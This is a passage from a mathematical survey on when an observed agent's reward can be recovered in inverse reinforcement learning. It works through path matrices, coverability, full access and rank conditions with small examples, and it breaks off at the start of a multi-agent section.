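Levine (2018) shows in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the formula's mistake is, in effect, to value an action by the logarithm of the average of $e^{V}$ over possible next states instead of the average of $V$. Here the soft values at time 1 are 0.69 in room 1 and 10.69 in room 2. Their average is 5.69, but the formula uses 10.00, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the better outcome. Levine points out that an agent with such values would take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

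The undetectable bonus adds 10 to the totals of some paths and nothing to others, so this problem is not weakly identifiable and therefore not strongly identifiable.

### The path matrix

When the observer knows the path totals, recovering the rewards means solving a linear system. The path matrix has one row for each path and one column for each state-action pair, and each entry counts how often the path visits the pair. If $\gamma=1$, multiplying this matrix by the vector of rewards gives the path totals. Kim and colleagues compare the task to network tomography, in which engineers use measurements along whole routes to infer properties of single links, such as delays.

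For two rooms with stay and move, and two decisions starting in room 1, the columns are (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay) and (2, move). The paths stay–stay, stay–move, move–stay and move–move give

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is 4, so the totals determine all four rewards. The observer doesn't know $Z$, but can use the log-probabilities −2.006, −2.006, −1.006 and −1.006 in place of the totals. The top row gives $r(1,\text{stay})=-1.003$, the next gives $r(1,\text{move})=-1.003$, and the last two rows give −0.003 for each action in room 2. These are the true rewards (0, 0, 1, 1), each lowered by 1.003, which is $\log Z$ divided by the number of decisions.

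In general, a weakly identifiable problem with one start state and $\gamma=1$ is strongly identifiable exactly when its path matrix has rank $nm$. The earlier condition required rank $nm-1$ because its matrix compared pairs of paths and so sent constant vectors to zero. The path matrix instead sends the vector of ones to a vector whose entries all equal $T$. If a change $k$ adds the same amount $c$ to every path, then subtracting $c/T$ from each entry of $k$ gives a vector in the null space. At rank $nm$ that vector must be zero, so $k$ is constant. For $\gamma<1$ the same argument works if a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$.

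The earlier example without the option of staying amounts to two rooms with two doors each, both leading to the other room. With two decisions, the rows for the four combinations of doors are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top and bottom rows have the same sum as the middle two, so the rank is 3. It remains 3 at every horizon of two or more decisions (with a single decision it is 2). At any even horizon, every path divides its decisions equally between the rooms, so the observer still cannot detect the change found earlier. With three decisions, every path makes two in room 1 and one in room 2, so the observer cannot detect a change that adds 1 in room 1 and subtracts 2 in room 2.

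### Reaching every pair at the same time

The path matrix soon becomes too large to write down. A deterministic five-by-five grid with four actions has $4^{15}$ paths of 15 decisions, more than a billion. Kim and colleagues therefore use a much smaller object, the domain graph. Its vertices are the $nm$ state-action pairs, and an edge runs from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ if action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to $s'$. In a deterministic problem, each pair leads to a single state, where the agent can choose any of $m$ actions, so each pair has $m$ outgoing edges. The grid's domain graph has 100 vertices and 400 edges, whatever the horizon.

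The graph is $T_0$-coverable if there is a pair at a start state from which the agent can reach every pair in exactly $T_0$ steps. In the two rooms with stay and move, an agent that begins with (1, stay) can be at either pair in room 1 after one step and at any of the four pairs after two steps, so $T_0=2$.

Kim and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a weakly identifiable problem with a $T_0$-coverable graph is strongly identifiable at every horizon from $2T_0$ upwards ($2T_0+1$ decisions in the numbering used here). Conversely, if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every pair can be reached from every other, but is not coverable, then the problem is not strongly identifiable at any horizon. The theorem applies to entropy-regularised agents and, more generally, to any objective with a unique optimal policy for which rewards with equivalent path totals lead to the same behaviour.

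A short argument gives the same bound. Let $\gamma=1$, let the agent make $2T_0+1$ decisions from a single start state, and let $k$ be a policy-preserving change, so that all complete paths have the same total of $k$. If the agent returns to the start state with $j$ decisions left, every way of finishing has the same total, $c_j$, because the paths share their beginning.

Coverability means that the agent can be back at its starting pair after exactly $T_0$ steps. It can also be back after $T_0+1$ steps, because some pair leads to the starting pair and the agent can be at that pair after $T_0$ steps. So $c_j$ exists both for $j=T_0+1$ and for $j=T_0$. Now choose any pair $v$ and a route of $T_0+1$ decisions that begins at the starting pair and ends with $v$. The whole route has total $c_{T_0+1}$, and without its last decision it has total $c_{T_0}$. Therefore

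$$k(v)=c_{T_0+1}-c_{T_0}.$$

The right side does not depend on $v$, so $k$ is constant. With a discount factor between 0 and 1, the left side becomes $\gamma^{T_0}k(v)$ and the conclusion is the same.

The bound can be far from tight. In the two rooms, it guarantees identifiability only from five decisions on, although two are enough. Cao and colleagues later gave a sharper bound for deterministic problems in which the agent can stay in its start state. If the agent can reach every state within $d$ moves, $d+1$ decisions suffice. In the two rooms $d=1$, so this bound gives the correct number, two.

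### Cycle lengths

Whether a strongly connected graph is coverable depends only on the lengths of its cycles. If the agent can return to its starting pair by loops of 3 and 5 steps, it can combine them to return after any number of steps from 8 up, though not after 7. It can therefore repeat loops near the start before heading to a distant pair, and so reach any pair at any sufficiently late time. If the loops instead have 4 and 6 steps, it can return only after an even number of steps.

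A graph is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. It follows from the loops above that a strongly connected, aperiodic graph is coverable. Conversely, if an agent can cover the graph in $T_0$ steps, it can also cover it in $T_0+1$, so the graph has return loops of both lengths. These lengths are consecutive, so no whole number greater than 1 divides both, and the graph is aperiodic.

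No two of the original loops need to have coprime lengths. For example, loops of 6, 10 and 15 steps through the same pair have no common divisor greater than 1, though any two of the lengths do. A lemma in Cao and colleagues implies that when all the lengths together have no such divisor, combining loops always produces two with coprime lengths, here 15 and 6 + 10 = 16.

If some number $p>1$ divides every cycle length, the pairs fall into $p$ groups that the agent visits in rotation. All paths from the start then make the same number of decisions in any given group, so the observer cannot detect a bonus for that group. The two rooms without a way to stay are the case $p=2$. A grid without self-transitions has the same problem, because every step moves the agent between black and white squares, as on a chessboard. In a five-by-five grid with slightly random moves and 15 decisions, Shehab and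 colleagues found that the reward was strongly identifiable when the agent could remain in its cell, but not when they removed self-transitions.

The agent need not be able to stay put, though. In a triangle of three rooms, for example, it might have to move clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. It can return to a room in 2 steps by going there and back, or in 3 by going all the way round, so the graph is aperiodic. Here $T_0=3$, so seven decisions are enough, but in fact three suffice. At the third decision the agent can be in any room, so the two actions in each room must have equal $k$. Then the room sequences 1–2–3, 1–2–1 and 1–3–1 have equal totals only if $k$ is the same in all three rooms.

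Kim and colleagues consider a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its behaviour in a maze with cheese, scents and traps. They recommend a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is, because a single self-loop makes a strongly connected graph aperiodic. They expect many physical environments to meet this condition, since there is often a resting state and an action that applies no force. Other assumptions could still fail in the maze. The mouse's reward may change during the run as it eats and becomes less hungry, and a trap it can't leave would keep the graph from being strongly connected.

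### Finding the period

A strongly connected graph is aperiodic when its period, the greatest common divisor of its cycle lengths, is 1. Listing all the cycles would take too long, but Denardo (1977), in *Periods of Connected Networks and Powers of Nonnegative Matrices*, showed how to compute the period in time proportional to the number of edges. Kim and colleagues use this method as their test for aperiodicity.

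One way to calculate the period is to choose any vertex and give every vertex a level, the smallest number of steps needed to reach it from the chosen one. Each edge from level $i$ to level $j$ gives the number $i+1-j$, and the period is the greatest common divisor of these numbers. It divides every cycle length because the levels cancel when the numbers are added around a cycle, leaving the cycle's length.

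In the two rooms with two doors each, if we start from one door in room 1, both doors in room 2 have level 1 and the other door in room 1 has level 2. Edges from room 2 back to the starting door give $1+1-0=2$, and edges from the other door in room 1 to room 2 give $2+1-1=2$. The remaining edges give 0. The period is 2, so the test fails. In the triangle, an edge that completes a trip there and back gives $1+1-0=2$, and an edge that completes the full circle gives $2+1-0=3$. The period is 1, so the test succeeds.

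For a deterministic five-by-five grid, the test involves checking 400 edges, whereas the path matrix would have a billion rows. However, a successful test shows only that the reward is strongly identifiable for some horizon. The horizon of the actual problem may be too short, as it is in the two-room example with a single decision. To determine whether a particular short horizon is long enough, the observer still needs to calculate a rank. The test also requires a strongly connected graph.

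### One-way doors

Suppose the agent can stay in room 1 or move to room 2, but both actions in room 2 keep it there. The graph is no longer strongly connected, but the path matrix for two decisions is the same as the one for stay and move. It has rank 4, so the problem is strongly identifiable.

Coverability still guarantees identifiability in such cases, and Kim and colleagues give a second algorithm that checks for coverability directly. It uses a matrix $M$ with one row and one column per state-action pair, whose entries are positive where the graph has an edge and zero elsewhere. An entry of $M^t$ is positive exactly when the agent can get from one pair to the other in $t$ steps. The algorithm computes $M^t$ for $t=(nm)^2$, which is always large enough, and looks for zeros in the rows of the initial pairs. As printed, it seems to require that all those rows have no zeros, but by the definition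 of coverability one such row is sufficient. The difference matters in the example, where the agent can still reach every pair if it begins by staying but not if it begins by moving.

Repeated squaring takes on the order of $(nm)^3\log(nm)$ operations and memory for $(nm)^2$ entries. The grid with 100 pairs requires the 10,000th power, which takes about 14 squarings of a 100-by-100 matrix. Only the pattern of zeros matters, so a program can replace each positive entry with 1 after every squaring to prevent overflow.

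This test is only sufficient. Kim and colleagues note that coverability is not necessary when the graph is not strongly connected. For example, suppose an agent starts at either of two entrances to a building, where it can stay or move into a shared hall that it cannot leave. With two decisions, the paths from each entrance link the rewards there to the rewards in the hall, so the reward is strongly identifiable. But the agent can never get from one entrance to the other, so the graph is not coverable.

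With a single start state and at least two decisions, however, coverability is necessary. If the agent cannot be in some state $u$ after its last decision, potential shaping with $\Phi=1$ at $u$ and 0 elsewhere adds the same total to every path, so the observer cannot detect it. In a strongly identifiable problem, the agent must therefore be able to end in any state, including the start state. From the start state it could reach any state in another $T$ steps, so the graph is $2T$-coverable.

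Kim and colleagues left open the exact conditions for graphs that are not strongly connected, whether those conditions can be tested efficiently, and when, if ever, stochastic problems are weakly identifiable. Their theorems on strong identifiability assume weak identifiability, and, as Shehab and colleagues point out, they gave no way to verify it except in deterministic problems. So if the mouse in the maze sometimes slips into the wrong corridor, showing that the graph is aperiodic is not enough to show that the observer can recover the mouse's reward.

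## Full access and full action-rank (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021)

After Kim and colleagues published their results, Cao and colleagues added a section on finite horizons to a later version of their own paper. The section covers random transitions, so it applies to the mouse that sometimes slips, and it allows any known terminal reward $g$. The reward must still be time-homogeneous. The section replaces the path counts with two conditions. The agent must be able to occupy any state when it makes its last decision, and different sequences of actions must make it divide its time between the states in different enough ways.

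### What a deadline reveals

In the two-room example with an infinite horizon, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, two agents with different rewards both stay or move with equal probability at every step. One agent receives the same reward for every action in both rooms. The other receives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving in room 1, and 0 for staying and −0.5 for moving in room 2.

If both agents instead have a fixed number of decisions and no terminal reward, only the immediate reward matters at the last decision. At that decision, the indifferent agent still leaves room 1 with probability 0.5. The other agent chooses as it would with $\gamma=0$, leaving room 1 with probability 0.62 and room 2 with probability 0.38, so an observer can tell the two apart.

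The second agent's rewards are zero rewards shaped with $\Phi=1$ in room 1 and 0 in room 2, so their discounted sum over $T$ decisions is $\Phi(s_0)-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. With a deadline, the last term is a penalty for ending in room 1. At the last decision this penalty, discounted by one step, is 0.5, which gives odds of $e^{0.5}$ in favour of room 2. At earlier decisions the agent still chooses evenly, because it can avoid the penalty equally well from either room, so only the last decision is informative in this example.

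The same term is a known hazard in reward design. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent without the entropy term chooses between two final states, worth 0 and 100, to which the designer has assigned potentials of 1000 and 10. In Grześ's sign convention, which is the opposite of the one used here, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the worthless state and $100+10\gamma$ for entering the good one, so it prefers the worthless state whenever $\gamma>10/99$. Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general requirement that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. When it does, shaping changes the agent's behaviour, which is a problem for the designer but helps an observer infer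 the reward.

### Why the observer must know the terminal reward

The analysis above assumed that the observer knew $g$ to be zero. Suppose the second agent also receives a terminal reward of 1 for ending in room 1. At the last decision in room 1, staying is worth $0.5+0.5\cdot1=1$, the same as moving. In room 2, staying is worth 0 and moving is worth $-0.5+0.5\cdot1=0$. This agent chooses evenly between staying and moving at every decision, just as an indifferent agent with no terminal reward would.

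The same thing happens in any environment. Replacing $r(s,a)$ by $r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ and $g$ by $g+\Phi$ raises every soft value $V_t(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ and leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer who doesn't know $g$ therefore faces the same ambiguity as in the infinite-horizon case, with at least one free number for each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude these changes by requiring the potential after the last decision to be zero.

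An observer cannot detect a wrong guess about $g$ from the data. If the observer's $g$ differs from the true one by $\Phi$, then the true reward shaped by $\Phi$ fits the policy perfectly at every decision, including the last. In the example, an observer who wrongly assumes $g=0$ will conclude that the second agent is indifferent. The conditions below may guarantee that this answer is unique, but only for the assumed $g$.

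An observer who stops watching before the deadline has a similar problem, because the agent's soft values at that moment act as a terminal reward that the observer doesn't know. An economist is in this position when a survey follows workers for a few years but not until they retire. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) analyse models of this kind and find that the data do not identify the payoffs in each period, but do identify how people would respond to a temporary policy that changes payoffs. This is consistent with shaping, since adding the same payments to a reward and to its shaped version leaves the two equivalent as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. They also find that predictions about changes in the transitions generally need further assumptions.

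### The two conditions

An MDP has *full access* at horizon $T$ from a start state $s_0$ if the agent can be in any state when it makes its last decision, at time $T-1$. One can check this by letting the agent choose actions at random, using any distribution that gives every action positive probability. The two rooms have full access from room 1 at $T=2$, but not at $T=1$, because the agent then makes its only decision in room 1.

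For the other condition, fix a sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-2}$ in advance and let the agent follow it whatever happens. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $e$ be the row vector with a 1 for the start state and zeros elsewhere. The occupancy vector, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, is

$$o(a_0,\dots,a_{T-2})=e+\gamma\,eP_{a_0}+\gamma^2eP_{a_0}P_{a_1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}eP_{a_0}\cdots P_{a_{T-2}}.$$

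The last action $a_{T-1}$ does not appear, because it affects only the state after the last decision. An MDP has *full action-rank* at horizon $T$ if the occupancy vectors of all these sequences span all $n$ dimensions, or equivalently, if the matrix with these vectors as rows has rank $n$.

In the two rooms with $T=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, staying first gives $(1.5,0)$ and moving first gives $(1,0.5)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the condition holds.

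This matrix has one column per state, whereas the path matrix of Kim and colleagues has one per state-action pair. The smaller matrix is enough because full access lets the observer learn about the actions separately, from the last decision.

### From the policy to the reward

Theorem 4 in Cao and colleagues applies to MDPs with full access and full action-rank at horizon $T$. If some time-homogeneous reward fits the policy, then the policy and the terminal reward determine that reward up to one constant. Conversely, an MDP with full access but without full action-rank is not identifiable.

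The derivation starts at the last decision. Write $v(s)$ for the unknown soft value $V_{T-1}(s)$. Since $V_T=g$, the identity for $\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}$ rearranges to

$$r(s,a)=v(s)+\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')\mid s,a].$$

The observer knows every term on the right except $v(s)$. Full access gives the observer this equation in every state, so the last policy determines the reward up to a function of the state, leaving $n$ unknown numbers instead of $nm$.

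The earlier decisions provide equations for these $n$ numbers. Substituting the formula for $r$ into the identity at an earlier time $t$ and solving for $V_t$ gives

$$V_t(s)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{T-1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}+v(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')-g(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

This equation holds for every action $a$, whether or not the agent likes it, because an entropy-regularised agent gives each action a probability that exactly reflects its value. The observer can therefore pick any action for time 0, apply the equation again at time 1 with any other action, and continue until $V_{T-1}=v$. Each sequence gives one linear equation,

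$$V_0(s_0)=o(a_0,\dots,a_{T-2})\cdot v+G(a_0,\dots,a_{T-2}),$$

where $G$ collects the terms the observer can compute, namely the expected discounted sum of the log-ratios and of the values of $g$.

The left side is an unknown number that is the same for every sequence. If the occupancy vectors span all $n$ dimensions, each value of $V_0(s_0)$ allows at most one $v$. The entries of every occupancy vector sum to $S=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, so raising $V_0(s_0)$ by $c$ raises every entry of $v$ by $c/S$. The reward then rises by $c/S$ for every state and action, and no observer can recover this constant.

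The calculation is short for the second agent in the two rooms, with $T=2$, $g=0$ and a start in room 1. At time 0 the observer sees an even choice. At time 1, the agent stays with probability 0.378 and moves with probability 0.622 in room 1, and these probabilities are reversed in room 2. The log-ratios for time 0 are $\log(0.378/0.5)\approx-0.281$ for staying and $\log(0.622/0.5)\approx0.219$ for moving. The two equations are

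$$V_0=1.5\,v_1-0.281,\qquad V_0=v_1+0.5\,v_2+0.219.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $v_1-v_2=1$. The observer can set $v_2=0$ and $v_1=1$, since the rewards are determined only up to an additive constant. Adding the logarithms of the last choice probabilities to these values gives rewards of 0.026 for staying and 0.526 for moving in room 1, and −0.474 and −0.974 in room 2. These are the true rewards, 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, each lowered by 0.474.

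The same reasoning applies to a policy-preserving change $k$. By full access, $k(s,a)$ must equal some function $u(s)$ of the state alone, and $o\cdot u$ must be the same for every action sequence. In a deterministic environment with full access, the number of free dimensions beyond the constant is therefore $n$ minus the rank.

Full access and full action-rank guarantee that at most one reward, up to a constant, explains the agent's behaviour, but the result has to assume that such a reward exists. It may not, because the observer usually has more equations than unknowns. Suppose the agent in the two rooms makes three decisions, with $\gamma=1$ and $g=0$, and chooses evenly at the last one. At the middle decision it leaves room 1 with probability 0.73. Room 2 must then be worth 1 more than room 1, so an agent in room 2 at the middle decision should stay with probability 0.73. If it chooses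 evenly there instead, no time-homogeneous reward explains its behaviour.

### A three-state example

Cao and colleagues illustrate their conditions with three states, A, B and C. The agent starts at A, from which it can go to B or C. From B it can only go to A, and from C it can only go to B. Suppose that every state has two actions, so at B both lead to A, and at C both lead to B. Since $\gamma=1$, the occupancy vectors count visits.

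With four decisions the agent can take three routes:

| Route | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 2, 2, 0 |
| A, B, A, C | 2, 1, 1 |
| A, C, B, A | 2, 1, 1 |

The last decision can fall in any of the three states, so there is full access. But there are only two different rows, so the rank is 2. Every route makes exactly two of its four decisions at A and the other two at B or C. Adding 1 at A and subtracting 1 at both B and C therefore leaves every total unchanged, so the observer cannot detect the change.

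A fifth decision resolves this:

| Route | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | 3, 2, 0 |
| A, B, A, C, B | 2, 2, 1 |
| A, C, B, A, B | 2, 2, 1 |
| A, C, B, A, C | 2, 1, 2 |

The rank is now 3. An agent with a reward of 1 at A and −1 at B and C collects 1 on the first of these routes and −1 on each of the others. With $\lambda=1$ and $g=0$, its first move is to B with probability

$$\frac{e+e^{-1}}{e+3e^{-1}}\approx0.81,$$

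while an indifferent agent goes to B with probability 0.5. With four decisions, both agents would have gone to B with probability 0.5.

The environment is strongly connected and has loops of lengths 2 and 3 through A, so it is aperiodic. The graph test would therefore have guaranteed identifiability at some horizon, but we need the ranks to see that four decisions are too few and five are enough.

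### What access requires

Full access is necessary for identifiability (Cao et al., 2021, Theorem 3). If the observer can determine the reward from $T$ decisions, then the MDP has full access at some horizon $T'\ge T$. Environments with unreachable states and periodic environments fail this condition, and earlier examples showed why their rewards are not identifiable.

The condition also fails if the agent can never return to its start state. Suppose the door of the maze closes behind the mouse. The mouse then makes exactly one decision at the entrance on every run, so giving the same bonus to every action there raises the total reward of all runs equally and doesn't change how they compare. The observer can still learn which way the mouse prefers to turn at the entrance, but not how much it likes being there.

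A start state that can't be revisited also lowers the rank. Its column in the occupancy matrix contains a 1 in every row. All the columns add up to $S$ in every row, so the start state's column equals that sum divided by $S$. The columns are therefore linearly dependent, and the rank is below $n$. In a periodic problem, the columns of each group add up to a fixed number, which again makes the columns of the matrix linearly dependent.

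Theorem 3 puts no upper limit on $T'$, but the shaping argument from the previous section, which also holds with random transitions, gives the sharper condition that every state must be reachable at time $T$ in an identifiable problem. This means the problem must have full access at horizon $T+1$.

However, full access at horizon $T$ itself is not necessary. Suppose we change the three-state example so that the agent can go to A or B from either B or C. With three decisions, it can make its last decision at A or B but not at C, so full access fails. Let $k$ be a policy-preserving change. Because the last decision can be made at A or B, $k$ must have the same value for both actions at A, say $\alpha$, and for both actions at B, say $\beta$. The routes A, B, A and A, B, B must have equal totals, so $2\alpha+\beta=\alpha+2\beta$ and hence $\alpha=\beta$. The two routes through C must also each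 total $3\alpha$, so $k=\alpha$ for both actions at C. Thus $k$ is constant, and the observer can identify the reward up to a constant.

Theorem 4 therefore does not determine whether the reward is identifiable when full access fails at the horizon in question. The reward may still be identifiable, as it is in this example.

### How long a horizon is enough

In Corollary 1, Cao and colleagues replace the rank calculation for deterministic environments with conditions on the graph. They assume $\gamma\neq0$, because an agent that ignored the future would reveal nothing about the relative values of states.

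The easiest case to prove is the bound of $d+1$ decisions mentioned earlier, which applies when the agent can stay in the start state and can reach every state from it within $d$ moves. The proof uses one route for each state $s$, in which the agent waits at the start and then takes a shortest path that reaches $s$ exactly at the last decision. These $n$ routes give full access. In order of the distance from the start to $s$, the route to $s$ is the first to visit $s$, because a shortest path to any other state that is no farther away cannot pass through $s$. Each route's occupancy vector is therefore independent of the earlier ones, so the rank is $n$.

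In a deterministic five-by-five grid where the agent can stay in any cell, starting in a corner gives $d=8$, so nine decisions are enough. Nine are also necessary, because the agent cannot make a decision in the opposite corner before its ninth. The theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees identifiability only for 17 or more decisions, because $T_0=8$. Starting in the middle cell gives $d=4$, so five decisions are enough.

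If the agent can't stay at the start but has two loops through it whose lengths $R$ and $R'$ have no common divisor greater than 1, then $d+RR'$ decisions are enough. The agent now fills the time by going round the loops instead of waiting. For the original three-state example, with loops of lengths 2 and 3 and $d=1$, this gives $2\times3+1=7$ decisions. The routes that Cao and colleagues construct are:

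| Route | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3, 2, 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3, 3, 1 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, C | 3, 2, 2 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4, 3, 0 |

One route per state is not enough here, because the route that ends at A after two long loops has the same counts as the route that ends at C. The last row, for the route that returns to A by three short loops, raises the rank to 3. By the earlier count, the example needs five decisions, two fewer than the seven in the guarantee.

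The published proof has a small gap. It relies on the lemma that every whole number from $RR'$ upwards is a combination of $R$ and $R'$ in at least two ways, but 7 is a combination of 2 and 3 in only one way, $2+2+3$. The construction therefore lacks its extra route at $T=8$, where the agent would have to return to A after seven moves. The result still holds in the example, because the visit counts at $T=8$ include $(4,3,1)$, $(4,4,0)$ and $(3,3,2)$, which are linearly independent. The extra route can end at B instead of A, since the agent can use the six moves before its final step for either three short loops or two long ones.

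The corollary's remaining case is a strongly connected, aperiodic environment, which always has suitable loops through the start state. Some horizon is therefore long enough, though the corollary does not give its length directly.

### Random transitions and enough actions

Corollary 2 extends these bounds to environments with random transitions in which the agent's actions are sufficiently varied. For each state, the matrix with one row of next-state probabilities per action must have rank equal to the number of states that can come next.

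Suppose the floor in the two rooms is slippery, so that each action has its intended effect with probability 0.9 and the opposite effect with probability 0.1. In room 1, staying gives the row $(0.9,0.1)$ and moving gives $(0.1,0.9)$. Two rows are independent and two states can follow, so the condition holds. The proof combines the actions with weights that may be negative. Here,

$$1.125\,(0.9,0.1)-0.125\,(0.1,0.9)=(1,0),$$

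which is the row for an action that always keeps the agent in room 1. No agent can take such an action, but the rank of a matrix depends only on which linear combinations of its rows are possible. With two decisions and $\gamma=1$, the occupancy vectors are $(1.9,0.1)$ and $(1.1,0.9)$. The same weights turn them into $(2,0)$, the vector for staying without slipping, and swapping the weights gives $(1,1)$, the vector for moving without slipping. The slippery rooms therefore have the same rank as the ordinary ones, and two decisions are enough.

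For longer horizons, the observer can repeat this step along any route. The weights at time 0 isolate one possible state at time 1, the weights for that state isolate one possible state at time 2, and so on. This gives separate visit counts for every route with positive probability, so the deterministic argument applies.

In the environment of Kim and colleagues where every action leads to every state with equal probability, all the rows are the same, so the condition fails, as it should. But an environment can fail the condition and still be identifiable. In the five-by-five grid that Shehab and colleagues tested, each of the four actions succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. An agent in the interior can therefore reach five cells but has only four actions, so at most four rows are independent. Corollary 2 does not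 apply, even though the reward is strongly identifiable at the horizon of 15 mentioned earlier. The full rank condition of Theorem 4 can handle such cases in principle, although the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

Cao and colleagues present Corollary 2 as an answer to Magnac and Thesmar's concern about terminal dates. With a time-homogeneous reward and a sufficiently rich choice of actions, a terminal date is enough for identification. Economists have found another way to avoid fixing a reference action's payoffs in advance. In *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model*, Bajari, Chu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the data identify the utilities of all actions when one action ends the process.

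### When the rank is too low but the reward is identifiable

Whether the converse in Theorem 4 holds depends on what counts as an action. Definition 3 defines full action-rank using sequences of actions, and the natural reading is that the agent fixes them in advance. On this reading, the converse is false in a random environment, as a three-state calculation shows.

The states are c, x and y, the agent starts at c and makes three decisions, and $\gamma=1$. There are three actions:

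| Action | At c | At x | At y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | to x or y, probability ½ each | stay at x | go to y's own state again |
| b | to x or y, probability ½ each | go to y | go to x |
| d | stay at c | go to c | go to c |

An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions is always as likely to be at x as at y. Actions a and b send it from c to each with probability one half. After that, staying or swapping keeps the two probabilities equal, and d returns the agent to c. Choosing d twice gives the occupancy vector $(3,0,0)$, choosing d once and a or b once gives $(2,0.5,0.5)$, and never choosing d gives $(1,1,1)$. The last two entries are equal in every vector, so the rank is 2. The agent can make its last decision in any of the three states, so there is full access. According to the converse, the reward should not be identifiable.

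The missing dimension is the difference between x and y. Suppose one agent is indifferent to everything, while another receives 1 for each decision at x, −1 for each decision at y and 0 at c, with $\lambda=1$ and $g=0$. If the second agent is at x at time 1, it can stay there for its last decision, swap to y or return to c. Its probability of staying is

$$\frac{e}{e+e^{-1}+1}\approx0.67,$$

while the indifferent agent stays with probability 0.33. An observer who knows the policy sees this difference immediately.

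The observer can identify the whole reward up to a constant. Let $k$ be a policy-preserving change. By full access, $k$ is a function $u$ of the state alone. Suppose an agent begins with action a. If it then stays wherever it lands, its expected total of $u$ is $u(c)+u(x)+u(y)$. If it instead stays at x but swaps at y, it makes its last decision at x either way, so its expected total is $u(c)+1.5\,u(x)+0.5\,u(y)$. The totals must be equal, so $u(x)=u(y)$. Remaining at c throughout gives $3u(c)$, which must also equal these totals, so $u(c)$ has the same value and $u$ is constant.

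The agent that swaps only at y chooses its second action based on the state it reaches, so it does not follow a fixed sequence. The proof of the converse uses only the equation for the start state, which averages over x and y. The equations at time 1 hold at x and y separately, so they contain the information that averaging removes.

A footnote in Cao and colleagues suggests the repair by allowing the set of actions to be replaced with the set of all rules that assign an action to each state. If an "action" in Definition 3 may be such a rule, the agent that swaps only at y contributes the occupancy vector $(1,1.5,0.5)$. Together with $(3,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, this vector gives rank 3, which agrees with the direct calculation.

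The converse is true with rules in place of actions, and the proof does not use full access. If the rank is below $n$, there is a non-zero vector $w$ whose product with every occupancy vector is zero. This $w$ cannot be constant, because the entries of each occupancy vector add up to $S$, which is positive. Adding $w(s)$ to the reward of every action in state $s$ leaves every policy's expected total unchanged, since choosing at random only averages over rules. The change is policy-preserving and not constant, so the reward is not identifiable.

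The two readings agree in deterministic environments, where an agent that knows its start state and past actions also knows its current state, so a rule can't do more than a fixed sequence. They also agree under the condition of Corollary 2, because the fixed sequences then already generate the visit counts of every route. In other random environments, a low rank over fixed sequences is inconclusive, and the observer has to compute the rank over rules. Each decision then has $m^n$ possible rules instead of $m$ actions, or 27 instead of 3 in the example.

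## Rank conditions for infinite horizons with several observed agents (2022)

A finite horizon helps the observer because the same reward must be consistent with choices made with different amounts of time left. An agent with an infinite horizon makes no such choices, so the observer can recover its reward from its policy only up to potential shaping. With two or more states, this always leaves more ambiguity than an added constant. Observing a second agent can help if it has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. The two agents may be the same agent before and after its environment changes, a case Rolland and colleagues consider especially relevant in economics and finance.

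### Two agents with the same reward

Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for agent $i$ under action $a$, and $\gamma_i$ its discount factor. A change $k$ to the reward is hidden from agent $i$ (policy-preserving for that agent) exactly when it is a shaping change, $k(\cdot,a)=w_i-\gamma_iP^i_aw_i$. A change hidden from both agents must have both forms at once, so

$$w_1-\gamma_1P^1_aw_1=w_2-\gamma_2P^2_aw_2\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

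This always has the solutions $w_1=c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $w_2=c/(1-\gamma_2)$, for which both sides equal the constant $c$. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has at least one of $w_1$ and $w_2$ constant. The other must then be constant too, because a non-constant potential never changes the reward by only a constant. The two policies therefore determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both.

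Cao and colleagues illustrated this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave an optimisation program the policy of an agent with discount factor 0.95 and ran the program from six random starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy closely but were not the true reward. When the program also had to match the policy of an agent with discount factor 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant each time, apart from small numerical errors. But they did not check whether the pair was value-distinguishing, and the definition gives no obvious way to do so.

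### The rank test

In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turn the definition into a calculation. They stack the equations for all $m$ actions into one matrix with $mn$ rows and $2n$ columns:

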